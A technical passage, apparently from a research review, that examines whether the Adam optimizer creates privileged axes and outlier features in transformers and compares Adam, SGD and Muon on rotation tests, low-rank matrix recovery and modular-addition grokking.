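Without weight decay and without a normalized unembedding, projection never led to generalization within 50,000 epochs. All ten runs succeeded in every other cell. With the normalized unembedding and a logit scale of 10, projection succeeded in all ten runs without weight decay, after 1,240 epochs on average. The effect of weight decay thus depends on what else limits the size of the vectors. Projection also changes the size of the logits, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the space's shape from the effect of its scale.

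In the same paper's one direct comparison of final geometry, the variance of the embeddings after 50,000 epochs was spread over the equivalent of 22.9 directions in the ordinary network and 80.2 in the complete spherical one. The spherical network had no weight decay and started with waves at a few frequencies in its embedding, so several causes could contribute. Random initial weights fill many directions, and without decay nothing steadily removes the unneeded ones, which probably explains much of the gap. The spherical network's result also means that correct addition does not require a collapse onto a few planes.

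Whether the spherical design works also depends on the task. In Yildirim's tests, it failed in all ten runs on composing permutations of five items, while layer normalization succeeded in eight. Hampton and colleagues saw it fail in all ten runs on addition mod 59, the task used in *The Clock and the Pizza*, but they started the embeddings with the same frequencies for every modulus and did not test others. With two layers, the spherical network generalized earlier than the ordinary one, but at epoch 50,000, 20 of its 25 runs were still above 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 23 of 25 for the ordinary network.

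## Test whether Adam chose the coordinates

Adam might favour some orientations of a network's circles in the residual stream, although the addition table and weight decay do not. Large language models, most of which are trained with Adam or a variant, have something like preferred axes, in that a few coordinates of the residual stream hold far larger values than the rest. To test whether Adam is responsible, researchers have swapped the optimizer and rotated the problem given to Adam.

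### Why no axis should be special

Let x be the residual stream, W_read a matrix that reads from it and W_write a matrix that writes to it. Pick any rotation R, replace W_write with R·W_write and W_read with W_read·Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, and treat the embedding and unembedding in the same way. The stream becomes Rx, and the next layer receives

(W_read Rᵀ)(R x) = W_read x,

as it did before, so the logits stay the same. In two dimensions, a rotation by 45 degrees turns a stream of (5, 0) into (3.54, 3.54), and each reading matrix turns it back before using it.

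Layer normalization hardly limits this freedom, because it divides the stream by its typical size, which a rotation preserves. But the standard version also subtracts the average over the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own trainable factor, and both operations depend on the axes.

Training could still prefer some orientations, but gradient descent does not. Let L(w) be the loss for weights w, and let L_R(w) = L(Rᵀw) be the same landscape after a rotation. The gradient of L_R at the point Rw is R∇L(w), so one step from there leads to

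Rw − ηR∇L(w) = R(w − η∇L(w)),

which is the original step, rotated. The same holds for every later step. From Gaussian starting weights, a learned feature therefore ends up pointing in a random direction. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, it typically puts about 1/√1280 of its length, or 3 per cent, into each.

### Adam's step depends on the axes

Adam moves each weight by η · m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and Adam corrects for this, so at the first step m equals the gradient g and v equals g². Ignoring ε, m/√v is then g/|g|, so every weight moves by the same amount and the sign of its gradient determines the direction.

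Take a gradient of (3, 1). Leaving out the learning rate and the minus sign, Adam's first step is (1, 1). Now rotate the whole problem by 45 degrees, take the step there and rotate the result back:

| Optimizer | Step without rotation | Gradient after rotation | Step after rotation | That step, rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 2.83) | (3, 1) |
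| Adam | (1, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The gradient points 18 degrees above the first axis. Adam moves at 45 degrees in one coordinate system and at 0 degrees in the other, where it does not change the second coordinate.

In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), a general rotation at the start of training changed Adam's final weights by 0.332 but left gradient descent's result the same up to rounding. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs at the start, which are symmetries that Adam preserves, changed its final weights by less than 10⁻¹⁵.

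Adam's scaling of individual weights also affects how each stream coordinate changes. Suppose a layer writes W_write · h to the stream, and let δ_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to stream coordinate i. For one training example, the gradient of the weight in row i and column j is δ_i · h_j, so gradient descent changes the stream in proportion to δ. Adam's first step changes each weight in proportion to the sign of δ_i · h_j, so stream coordinate i changes in proportion to sign(δ_i) · Σ|h_j|. Every coordinate with a nonzero gradient therefore moves equally far, however small that gradient is.

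This proves that Adam can treat the axes as special, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates should grow huge. If anything, a step of (1, 1) spreads the change more evenly over the coordinates than (3, 1) does. Any concentration must build up over many steps, as the averages v of different weights diverge, and the derivation doesn't show how. The claim that Adam causes the concentration therefore relies on experiments.

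### Outliers in a model of 200 million parameters

Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain residual stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values line up with coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. Following Dettmers, they counted any value with an absolute value above 6 as an outlier. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that produced outliers.

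The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used the kurtosis of the stream, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's vector, it is the average fourth power of the coordinates' distance from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. Gaussian numbers have a kurtosis of 3. A vector that points in a random direction has coordinates that behave like Gaussian draws, so a network without special axes should also score about 3. At the other extreme, a vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 1,280 scores 1,278. (Some researchers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis, which is 0 for Gaussian numbers.)

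The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, which confirms that the heavy tails are specific to the original axes. As Elhage and colleagues note, a kurtosis of 3 in the original coordinates would not have ruled out special axes, because features that are themselves Gaussian would give 3 in any coordinates.

They then tested two explanations other than the optimizer. To test layer normalization, they trained a model with a version that works identically in any rotated coordinate system, because it subtracts no mean and has a single trainable scale for the whole stream. The model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

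The other explanation was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small number can be lost when it is added to a large one. In 16-bit arithmetic, for instance, numbers between 512 and 1,024 are 0.5 apart, so adding 0.1 to 600 gives 600. A network might therefore gain from keeping large features in their own coordinates. If so, rotating a trained network should hurt its performance. Rotating every matrix of the model with the new normalization changed its test loss, about 3.02, by much less than the loss varies between random starts.

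Rounding could still matter for the gradients during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote back. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained as well as the ordinary one and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream.

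The first model still had special axes, however. After the rotation, in the coordinates in which the layers compute, its activations had tails about as heavy as those in the ordinary model. The outliers had followed the coordinates in which the network stores its weights, as we would expect if Adam caused them, because Adam scales each stored weight separately. In the second model, whose layers shared no coordinates, the tails were small. Apparently one layer alone produces only a weak effect, and large outliers need many layers that share the same axes.

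Elhage and colleagues concluded that Adam was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation they knew of, and that their experiments suggested it was the cause. They said they had not proved this, because an unidentified mechanism could also be at work. All their models used the same kind of optimizer, and they chose not to run follow-up experiments that might have settled the question.

### Matched models under Adam and SGD

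A follow-up test is to train the same language model with two different optimizers. A transformer with 12 million parameters that learns to write simple children's stories is small enough for this. Under Adam, its excess kurtosis rose throughout training and ended above 100. Under SGD with momentum, which is rotation-equivariant, it stayed near 0. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the lack of outliers is not simply due to a worse model.

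Kaul, Ma and colleagues (*From Attention to Activation*, 2024) made a similar comparison with GPT-2, an older language model design, tuning the learning rate and its schedule for each optimizer. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp divides each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, as Adam does, but keeps no running average of the gradient itself. The division alone therefore seems enough to produce outliers, and the running average appears to make them larger. SGD also learned most slowly and ended with the worst predictions, so this comparison is weaker than the one with matched losses.

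Their next experiment avoids that weakness by keeping Adam and changing only its coordinates. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients with fixed orthogonal matrices, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back, as in the last row of the table above. Outliers disappeared without loss of performance. Together with a change to the attention formula, OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

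Activations can have a kurtosis of 3 in the ordinary coordinates and still have special axes in other directions. This was true of the first of the two rotated models that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained. The OrthoAdam result shows that the ordinary coordinates lose their special role when Adam stops working along them, but not whether other axes become special instead.

The outliers also cause a practical problem, which explains much of the interest in them. Engineers often round a model's numbers to 4 bits to save memory, which leaves 16 levels. If one value is 100 and the rest lie between −1 and 1, evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100 are about 13 apart, and nearly every other value loses its detail. Kaul and colleagues tested a basic method of rounding weights and measured the damage by perplexity, a score for next-word prediction in which lower is better. Rounding raised the perplexity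 of GPT-2's largest public version from 23.2 to 7,981.8. The perplexity of their own model of similar size, trained with OrthoAdam and the new attention formula, rose from 13.3 to 13.6.

### Rotating the problem that Adam solves

If Adam depends on the axes, it may also learn faster along some axes than others. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested this by rotating all of a network's weights together. At each step they computed the gradient, rotated it, computed Adam's step in the rotated space, and rotated that step back before applying it.

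A full rotation matrix for a network with 124 million weights would have more than 10¹⁶ entries, so they shuffled the weights and rotated them in blocks of 768. As a check, they trained GPT-2 with SGD, and its loss was the same with and without the rotation.

Under Adam, rotating all the weights slowed the training of GPT-2 (124 million parameters, trained on web text) by 16 per cent and that of a small vision transformer (22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet) by 96 per cent. It slowed ResNet-50 very little. SGD competes well with Adam on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, so Adam probably gains little there from scaling each weight's update separately.

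Suppose two weights have independent gradients that fluctuate around zero, with average squares of 9 and 1. Adam divides the first gradient by 3 and the second by 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both average squares are (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so Adam divides both gradients by 2.24 and no longer boosts the second weight's gradient relative to the first's. Maes and colleagues saw this effect in GPT-2, where Adam's averages of squared gradients, v, were much more alike after training under a full rotation.

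How much a rotation hurts training depends on which weights it mixes. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no significant damage in any of the three networks, and GPT-2 improved slightly. Mixing the weights that leave the same neuron was worse, mixing a whole layer was worse still, and mixing the whole network was worst. The most sensitive part of GPT-2 was the embedding table. Rotating across the table slowed training noticeably, but rotating only within each token's vector did not.

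They suspect that token frequency explains the difference. A rare word's vector gets small or infrequent gradients, and Adam compensates with larger steps. Mixing rare and common words removes that advantage, but rotating within each word's vector preserves it.

The distinction also separates Adam's speed from the geometry it produces. Rotating the residual stream includes rotating every token's vector in the same way. If this does no harm, Adam's speed comes from treating tokens differently and doesn't depend on any particular stream axes. The models with built-in rotations that trained as well as the ordinary one support the same conclusion, as does OrthoAdam. Adam seems to produce special axes in the stream without benefiting from them.

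Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, ran a controlled version of the rotation test. They minimized a bowl-shaped function of 1,000 variables whose curvature was 1 along ten axes and fell off quickly along most of the others. They then rotated the bowl by increasing amounts and tuned the learning rate each time. As a comparison they used AdaSGD, a rotation-equivariant relative of Adam that divides all coordinates by one common number. The losses after 100 steps were:

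| Optimizer and rotation | Curvature measure | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no rotation | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| Adam, smallest rotation | 0.083 | 0.00066 |
| Adam, second rotation | 0.507 | 0.00134 |
| Adam, third rotation | 1.237 | 0.00183 |
| Adam, largest rotation | 2.599 | 0.00254 |
| AdaSGD, any rotation | not affected by rotation | 0.00405 |

The curvature measure is the sum of the absolute values of all second derivatives, divided by the number of variables. Rotation can raise it. A function of two variables that curves only along the first axis has second derivatives 1, 0, 0 and 0, which sum to 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, all four are 0.5 in size, and the sum is 2. With d variables, the sum can rise from 1 to d. Xie and colleagues proved that Adam without momentum converges faster when this sum is small, and the losses in the table follow the same order as the sums.

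In the GPT-2 experiment, with 124 million parameters and no weight decay, Adam on the rotated loss ("rotated Adam") learned more slowly than AdaSGD. If the rotation only evened out Adam's scaling, the two should have performed about equally, so the rotated steps were in some way worse than steps with no separate scaling. The curvature measure is consistent with this. It was 2.4 for Adam, 14.4 for rotated Adam and 4.2 for AdaSGD's equivalent. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, rotated Adam did better than AdaSGD. With batches of 256 images, the training loss after 20 epochs was 0.036 for Adam, 0.049 for rotated Adam, 0.072 for SGD and 0.079 for AdaSGD.

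These experiments measure how fast the loss falls, so they give little evidence about the shape of the learned vectors. Rotating all the weights mixes different layers, or at least different rows of a matrix, so it does not correspond to any rotation of the residual stream. Together, the two sets of experiments support a narrower claim than either does alone, which is that the axes of weight space matter for Adam's speed and the axes of the stream become special as a side effect.

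### Other optimizers at a larger scale

Researchers can also reduce Adam's dependence on the axes without removing it. When ε in the formula is much larger than √v, Adam behaves more like SGD. For the gradient (3, 1), ε = 0 gives equal steps, while ε = 10 gives steps of 3/13 and 1/11, a ratio of 2.5. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising ε or lowering the learning rate slowed the growth of kurtosis in transformers that normalize the input of each layer. Using SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in coordinates fitted to recent gradients, also slowed it. In one of the paper's transformer designs, kurtosis peaked within the first 10,000 steps and then fell, so a comparison of optimizers can depend on when researchers measure it.

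Larger models need an optimizer that is both fast and rotation-equivariant, and SGD is too slow. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Muon writes a weight matrix's gradient as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the strengths along separate directions, and takes the step UVᵀ. Rotating the gradient's rows or columns rotates U or V, so the step rotates in the same way. If the gradient is the single-row matrix (3, 1), Muon gives (0.95, 0.32), which keeps the gradient's direction.

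They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. With Adam, the excess kurtosis was 1,818.56. Replacing Adam with Muon alone did not prevent the outliers. The excess kurtosis was still 361.35 in a version that also used Muon for the embedding table. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with two changes to the architecture: a normalization with one scale for the whole stream, and a trainable matrix next to the embedding and unembedding tables, which still trained with Adam. The other Muon versions ranged from 66.69 to 1,575.12. A model with all three changes stayed free of outliers over a trillion tokens and took 2 per cent longer to train.

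This result weakens the argument by elimination. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out layer normalization because they still found outliers after removing its axis-dependent parts. Their experiment shows that outliers can form without those parts when Adam is used, but it cannot show that normalization would be harmless without Adam. In the larger Muon models, the separate scales in the normalization and the Adam-trained embeddings are both plausible sources of the remaining effect. Adam is a sufficient cause in the smaller models, but the evidence does not show that it is the only one.

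*S2D* (2026) makes a bolder claim, that the size of outliers is a preventable artifact of AdamW. It cites the contrast between Adam and SGD, the effect of rotating Adam's coordinates, and the link between outliers and large separate learning rates. This is good evidence that Adam plays a role in the models tested, but it doesn't explain how outliers start in a particular coordinate or why the layers agree on it.

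Large activations also have causes unrelated to the choice of axes. Many language models direct most of their attention to the first token of a text, and researchers have proposed that this behaviour produces the outlier coordinates. But when Kaul and colleagues changed the attention formula to let a head attend to nothing, the share of cases in which the first token received the most attention fell from 53 to 2 per cent, and the outlier coordinates remained. Conversely, a model that Park and colleagues built without outliers still concentrated its attention on particular tokens. A third phenomenon, massive activations, is the appearance of extreme values at a few tokens, such as the first one, and probably has its own mechanism. A high average kurtosis can reflect both these values and coordinates that are large for every token.

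The tests are also limited in scale. The closest match between Adam and SGD comes from a model with 12 million parameters, while Dettmers found outliers most consistently in much larger models. Kaul and colleagues calculate that kurtosis grows with the width of the stream when one coordinate dominates, so values from models of different widths are not comparable.

### From outliers to circles

An outlier coordinate shows that the axes matter, but not that the features a network computes with lie along them. "Privileged" can also describe structure unrelated to the axes. In a 2026 forum post, Guda finds that the direction for the token the model predicts lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the residual stream varies most. Rotating the network preserves these angles, so Adam's preference for axes cannot explain them by itself.

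Suppose a network trained on modular addition has a stream of 128 coordinates, as in Zhong and colleagues' transformers, and its embedding consists of three circles of equal size in perpendicular planes. If the planes are randomly oriented, the kurtosis of a number's vector is about 3. If each circle lies exactly along its own pair of axes, only six coordinates are nonzero, and the average kurtosis is about 32. Partial alignment would give a value in between. The aligned value depends on the number of circles. With 64 equal circles, each along its own pair of axes, the circles would fill the stream and the average kurtosis would be only 1.5, so a researcher who looks only for values above 3 would miss the alignment.

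## Compare gradient descent, Adam and Muon on one problem

Nobody knows which solution a language model should find, so it is hard to say how much an optimizer changed the result. Devender Singh's preprint, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, instead uses a problem with a known answer. The optimizer must recover a hidden matrix from so few measurements that many matrices fit them, and the inductive bias of the training determines which one it finds.

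### A rotation inside a product

The model is a product of two trainable matrices, W = UVᵀ, each with k columns. Multiplying both by the same k × k rotation Q does not change the product:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ.

For example, if each matrix has a single row, U = (3, 4) and V = (2, 1) give 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. Applying the same rotation to both turns them into (5, 0) and (2, −1), which also give 10. The residual stream has the same symmetry.

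When the factors rotate, their gradients rotate with them, so a gradient G becomes GQ. An optimizer with the step Φ(G) therefore keeps rotated copies of a model equivalent if

Φ(GQ) = Φ(G)Q for every rotation Q.

Gradient descent passes this test. Adam fails it at the first step, because it rescales each weight separately.

Building on a theorem by Villar and colleagues (2021), Singh shows that a rule that uses only the current gradient passes exactly when it has the form Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)·G. The rotation does not change GGᵀ, which holds the inner products between the rows of G. Such a rule can rescale and mix the rows, but it cannot single out a column.

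A quicker test applies to optimizers that amount to steepest descent under a norm, a measure of a matrix's size. These optimizers take the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of a given size. An optimizer passes if rotating any matrix in this way leaves the matrix's norm unchanged. Gradient descent uses the root of the sum of squares, which is 5 for both (3, 4) and (5, 0). Muon uses the largest singular value, which a rotation also preserves. Adam roughly uses the largest entry, which is 4 for (3, 4) and 5 for (5, 0). An optimizer that passes is equivariant, but the test does not cover every equivariant rule, because some do not come from any norm.

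### Nine optimizers and one hidden matrix

The hidden matrix has 40 rows, 40 columns and rank 3, so 231 free numbers determine its 1,600 entries. The training data are 462 measurements, each a randomly weighted sum of all the entries. U and V are also 40 × 40, so the model can represent any matrix of that size. Their entries start at a scale of about 0.001. Every run trains without weight decay until the training loss falls below 10⁻⁷.

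The error is the size of the difference between the learned and hidden matrices, divided by the size of the hidden one. An all-zero matrix would score 1. The effective rank counts the directions a matrix uses, weighted by their strength, so three equally strong directions give 3. These are the averages over three random seeds:

| Optimizer | How it sets the step | Respects the rotation | Error | Effective rank |
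|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Gives all directions of the gradient equal strength | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | Multiplies the gradient by a constant | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Works like Adam, with one scale for all weights | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Rescales with matrices built from past gradients | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | Takes signs of a smoothed gradient | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
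| Signum | Takes signs of the momentum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | Scales each weight separately, without momentum | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | Scales with row and column averages | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | Scales each weight separately, with momentum | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The worst run of an equivariant optimizer had an error of 0.313, and the best run of a coordinate-wise optimizer had an error of 0.337, so only a narrow gap separates the two groups.

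Singh chose each learning rate by its error against the hidden matrix, on the same three seeds. This shows every optimizer at its best, but it relies on the matrix the optimizers are supposed to recover. With the learning rate that fits the measurements fastest, eight of the nine optimizers stay in their groups and Muon's error rises to 0.91. Adam's error stays between 0.56 and 0.58 over learning rates that differ by a factor of 100, so tuning the learning rate does not fix it here. Gradient descent is more sensitive. Its error grows from 0.113 to 0.437 when the learning rate rises tenfold, and from 0.131 to 0.318 when the starting weights are ten times larger. Its preference for low rank therefore depends on a small learning rate and small starting weights.

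To find out what spoils Adam's result, Singh built a family of optimizers between Adam and scalar-Adam. Where Adam divides each weight's step by √v, the new family divides it by

(√v)^p · s^(1−p),

where s is the root of the average of v over all weights. At p = 1 this is Adam, and at p = 0 all weights share one scale. Momentum stays the same throughout. As p falls from 1 to 0, the error falls steadily from 0.570 to 0.201 and the effective rank from 14.5 to 5.4. The trend is also steady at four of five fixed learning rates, so it does not come from retuning.

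Another variant shares the scale only within each row of a factor. It respects the rotation but still gives different rows different step sizes. Its error of 0.461 closes about 30 per cent of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. Singh attributes that part of the gap to the broken symmetry and the rest to the unequal steps. The split is rough, because pooling within rows restores the symmetry by making some of the steps equal.

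Orientation alone does not seem to make Adam worse. Rotating the starting weights changes Adam's final matrix but changes the average error by only −0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.017. The starting weights are Gaussian, so no orientation can be better on average. Adam's dependence on the axes and its high error both result from scaling weights separately.

### Small singular values

Respecting the rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good recovery, and the preprint reports exceptions in both directions:

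- An equivariant variant of gradient descent, which rescales each factor using the other one, has an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's.
- Shampoo adds a constant, called damping, to its accumulated matrices. With this constant fixed, it does worse than Adam at four of five larger sizes, up to 256 × 256.
- Signum fails the symmetry test, but it recovers the matrix almost exactly if its learning rate decays slowly enough. Its error is 0.445 after 20,000 steps, 0.054 after 40,000 and close to zero after 60,000. This works only with large steps and a hidden matrix of exactly low rank.

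Equivariance determines which starting points lead to equivalent results, but not what those results are. The results also depend on how far the optimizer moves the weights along weak directions compared with strong ones. Gradient descent moves the weights along each singular direction of the gradient in proportion to its singular value, while an idealized Muon moves them equally along all directions.

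Suppose a model has two independent directions with target strengths 1 and 0.5, both starting at strength 0.000001. Under gradient descent with small steps, a direction with target s and current strength w grows at a rate proportional to w(s − w). When the strong direction reaches 0.9, the weak one is at 0.003. Under equal-rate growth, the square roots of both strengths rise at the same speed, so the weak direction reaches 0.5 before the strong one reaches 0.9.

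Gradient descent thus learns a simple approximation first and adds detail later. Stopping at the first solution that fits the data then tends to give a low-rank one. Muon gives up this order, and yet it rebuilt the low-rank matrix best. Singh explains this with a result by Kang and colleagues (2026), who found equal growth well suited to targets that really have low rank. To test the limits of that explanation, Singh mixed the rank-3 matrix with a weak tail of many other directions and ran ten seeds for each mixture:

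| Share of the target in the tail | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.555 | 0.191 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.597 | 0.354 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.685 | 0.580 |
| 25% | 0.727 | 0.776 | 0.752 |

Muon loses its lead when about 4 per cent of the target's energy (its sum of squares) lies in the tail. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), whom Singh cites, make a related argument that Muon lacks gradient descent's preference for simple solutions and so can be more prone to fit spurious features (patterns that accompany the right answer in the training data but do not cause it). How much this matters depends on the data.

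### Twin runs

In a transformer there is no hidden matrix to compare with, but researchers can still test whether the optimizer respects a symmetry. An attention head turns one position's vector into a query and another's into a key, and scores the pair by their inner product. The scores depend on the two weight matrices only through W_QᵀW_K, so rotating the queries and keys together leaves every score the same. Singh trains pairs of networks on the same data in the same order, with the same optimizer, and compares four kinds of pair:

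- The rotated twin starts with the queries and keys of each head rotated, so it computes the same function.
- The identical twin starts from the same weights and checks the code.
- The noise twin starts with random changes of about 10⁻⁷ in the weights. It shows how far apart tiny errors alone can drive two runs.
- The unrelated twin starts from a different initialization and shows how far apart two ordinary runs end up.

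An optimizer breaks the symmetry if the rotated twin drifts further away than the noise twin. Other researchers can use the same design for any exact symmetry of a network. Singh removed the biases and the normalization of queries and keys to make the symmetry exact.

The main test used addition mod 47 and a transformer with two layers and four heads. After one step of Adam, the rotated twins' logits differed by 0.36 per cent and the noise twins' by 0.00003 per cent. At the end of training, the rotated twins' logits differed by 77 per cent on held-out sums, and their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56 per cent. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the rotated twins differed only by rounding error.

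The Muon runs show why the noise twin is necessary. In this experiment, the rotated twins ended 85 per cent apart and the noise twins ended 87 per cent apart, so Muon's training magnified tiny errors and the rotation did not add to the difference. Without the noise twins, the 85 per cent gap would look like a broken symmetry.

The 56 per cent is weak evidence about which algorithm the networks learned, because all of them got only about 40 per cent of the held-out sums right, so none had fully generalized. The product W_QᵀW_K also changes when the whole residual stream rotates, but the twins' logits differ too much for them to be the same function in different coordinates. We would need to train Adam's twins until they grok to find out whether they learn different frequencies, or whether one learns a disc and the other a torus.

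Averaging the twins' weights gives another measure of distance. On a small character-level language model, Singh aligned the heads of Adam's rotated twins and averaged the two networks. This raised the loss by 0.052, compared with 1.72 for networks from different starts. The increase was much smaller if the twins had trained together for 100 steps before one was rotated. So Adam's twins remain far more alike than networks from different starts, and the separation that raises the loss after averaging happens early.

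### How Muon computes its step

Muon tries to set all singular values of the momentum, a running sum of recent gradients, to 1. Computing them exactly is slow, so it uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides the momentum by its overall size to get a matrix X and then repeats, usually five times,

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each Newton–Schulz iteration in Muon keeps the singular directions of X and turns each singular value σ into aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. The usual coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. If the momentum has singular values of 3 and 0.3, dividing by its size gives 1.00 and 0.10. One iteration gives 0.70 and 0.34, and five give 0.70 and 0.71, which are almost equal but still below 1.

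Muon usually trains only the hidden matrices, while AdamW trains the embedding and the unembedding. A "Muon" network for modular addition therefore still learns the circles in its embedding with AdamW, though the embedding's gradients pass through weights that Muon trained.

### What Muon changes on modular addition

Muon makes small transformers grok sooner. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, also a single-author study, took the update apart to find out why. Besides equalizing the singular values, Muon multiplies each step by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Wang switched the two parts on and off in a one-layer transformer for addition mod 97, with five seeds for each version:

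| Version | Steps to first reach 95% test accuracy | Steps until it stays there |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Equalized singular values only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Shape factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |
| Full Muon with one iteration instead of five | 1,544 | 3,136 |

The gain comes from equalizing the singular values, and the shape factor adds nothing. The ranking depends on how we define grokking. With one iteration, the network reaches 95 per cent accuracy first, but its accuracy often drops afterward. When Wang also removed the shape factor, accuracy collapsed after first reaching that level in six of eight seeds.

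Even the stability of full Muon is uncertain. In a separate sweep at the same learning rate, it needed 4,744 steps on average before accuracy stayed above 95 per cent. Wang does not explain the difference, but a longer run could cause it by leaving more time for a collapse. On subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW.

The optimizer also changes how many frequencies the network uses. AdamW concentrated the embedding on a few frequencies, as in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, while Muon left the frequencies almost equally strong. Wang rejected the explanation that Muon moves the embedding less, because the embedding changed by 99 per cent of its original size under both optimizers. But a change of that size doesn't show that the embedding's pattern changed. If weight decay shrank a random embedding to 1 per cent of its length, the change would also be 99 per cent, and the frequencies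 would stay equally strong. The angle between the old and new embeddings would be a better test.

Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) saw a similar spread in the final residual stream of transformers trained on addition mod 113 (*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*). They treated each coordinate as a table over all pairs (a, b) and split it into waves, including waves in a alone, b alone, a + b and a − b. The network trained with Muon used the equivalent of 326 waves, and the one trained with AdamW used 5. Waves in a + b made up 28 per cent of the variation with Muon and 91 per cent with AdamW. Two networks can therefore learn the same table while one carries far more activity that the sum does not require.

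*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) offers a possible reason. In a two-layer network with squared activations, each neuron at first learns independently by climbing an energy function. For addition modulo an odd number, each peak of this function corresponds to a single frequency. Several neurons can climb the same peak at this stage, so some frequencies may have no neuron. Muon weakens the directions that other neurons already occupy, which steers the remaining neurons towards unoccupied peaks.

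Tian's theorem puts a number on this. Suppose the network has L features to learn, and neurons that learn independently need T₀ of them on average to cover every feature. If Muon trains the neurons one after another, the average falls to

2^(−a) · T₀ + (1 − 2^(−a)) · L,

where a is a parameter of the starting weights' distribution. If the 29 frequencies for p = 59 are equally likely, independent neurons need about 115 to cover them, while Muon with a = 2 needs about 50. The theorem assumes perpendicular features, a particular distribution of starting weights and neurons that train in sequence, none of which holds exactly in Wang's or Janati and colleagues' transformers. It also covers the neurons' own weights, whereas Wang measured an embedding that AdamW trained. It makes a wide spread of frequencies plausible without proving that this mechanism produced it.

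### Accuracy collapses while the frequencies stay

Networks that grok under Muon can later stop generalizing. In one run by Janati and colleagues, test accuracy fell from 100 to 19 per cent within ten steps and returned to 99.9 per cent within 300. During the fall, the same five frequencies stayed dominant, and the distribution of strength over all 56 frequencies hardly changed (cosine similarity 0.99). Checking only the frequencies would therefore have shown the same geometry before and after.

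To find which part of the network caused the collapse, they saved five networks just before and just after one, then paired the unembedding from each checkpoint with the residual vectors from the other. The old unembedding still worked on the new residual vectors, but the new unembedding failed on the old ones. AdamW trains the unembedding in these networks, so an AdamW step caused the collapse, not a Muon step.

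The size of the residual vectors explains how one small step can do this. Let μ be the average of the final vectors and ΔW_U the change in the unembedding. The change in the logits for a vector h is then

ΔW_U(h − μ) + ΔW_U μ.

The second term raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others by the same amounts for every input. The length of μ had grown to more than 10,000, so a small ΔW_U produced a large shift. In one network, the second term alone cut test accuracy from 100 to 0.9 per cent, while the first term alone left it at 100.

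Rounding was part of the cause, because the usual 32-bit calculation gives slightly wrong gradients when the loss is almost zero. After Janati and colleagues corrected the calculation, all five networks reached step 100,000 without such a collapse. When they also added normalization layers, four new networks still collapsed, this time through the embedding. Networks trained entirely with AdamW also collapsed in four of the seven settings that grokked, so the problem isn't specific to Muon.

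### Features of images and text

The toy tasks suggest that Muon spreads a network's activity over more directions, and Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, found the same in larger models. They trained ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet with SGD, Adam and Muon, and two GPT-2 models on web text with Adam and Muon.

Models trained with Muon were more robust to corrupted images and text, and their features transferred better to new tasks. Their hidden vectors also had a higher effective rank. A simple classifier trained on each layer separated the right answer from the others by a wider margin for Muon in nearly every layer.

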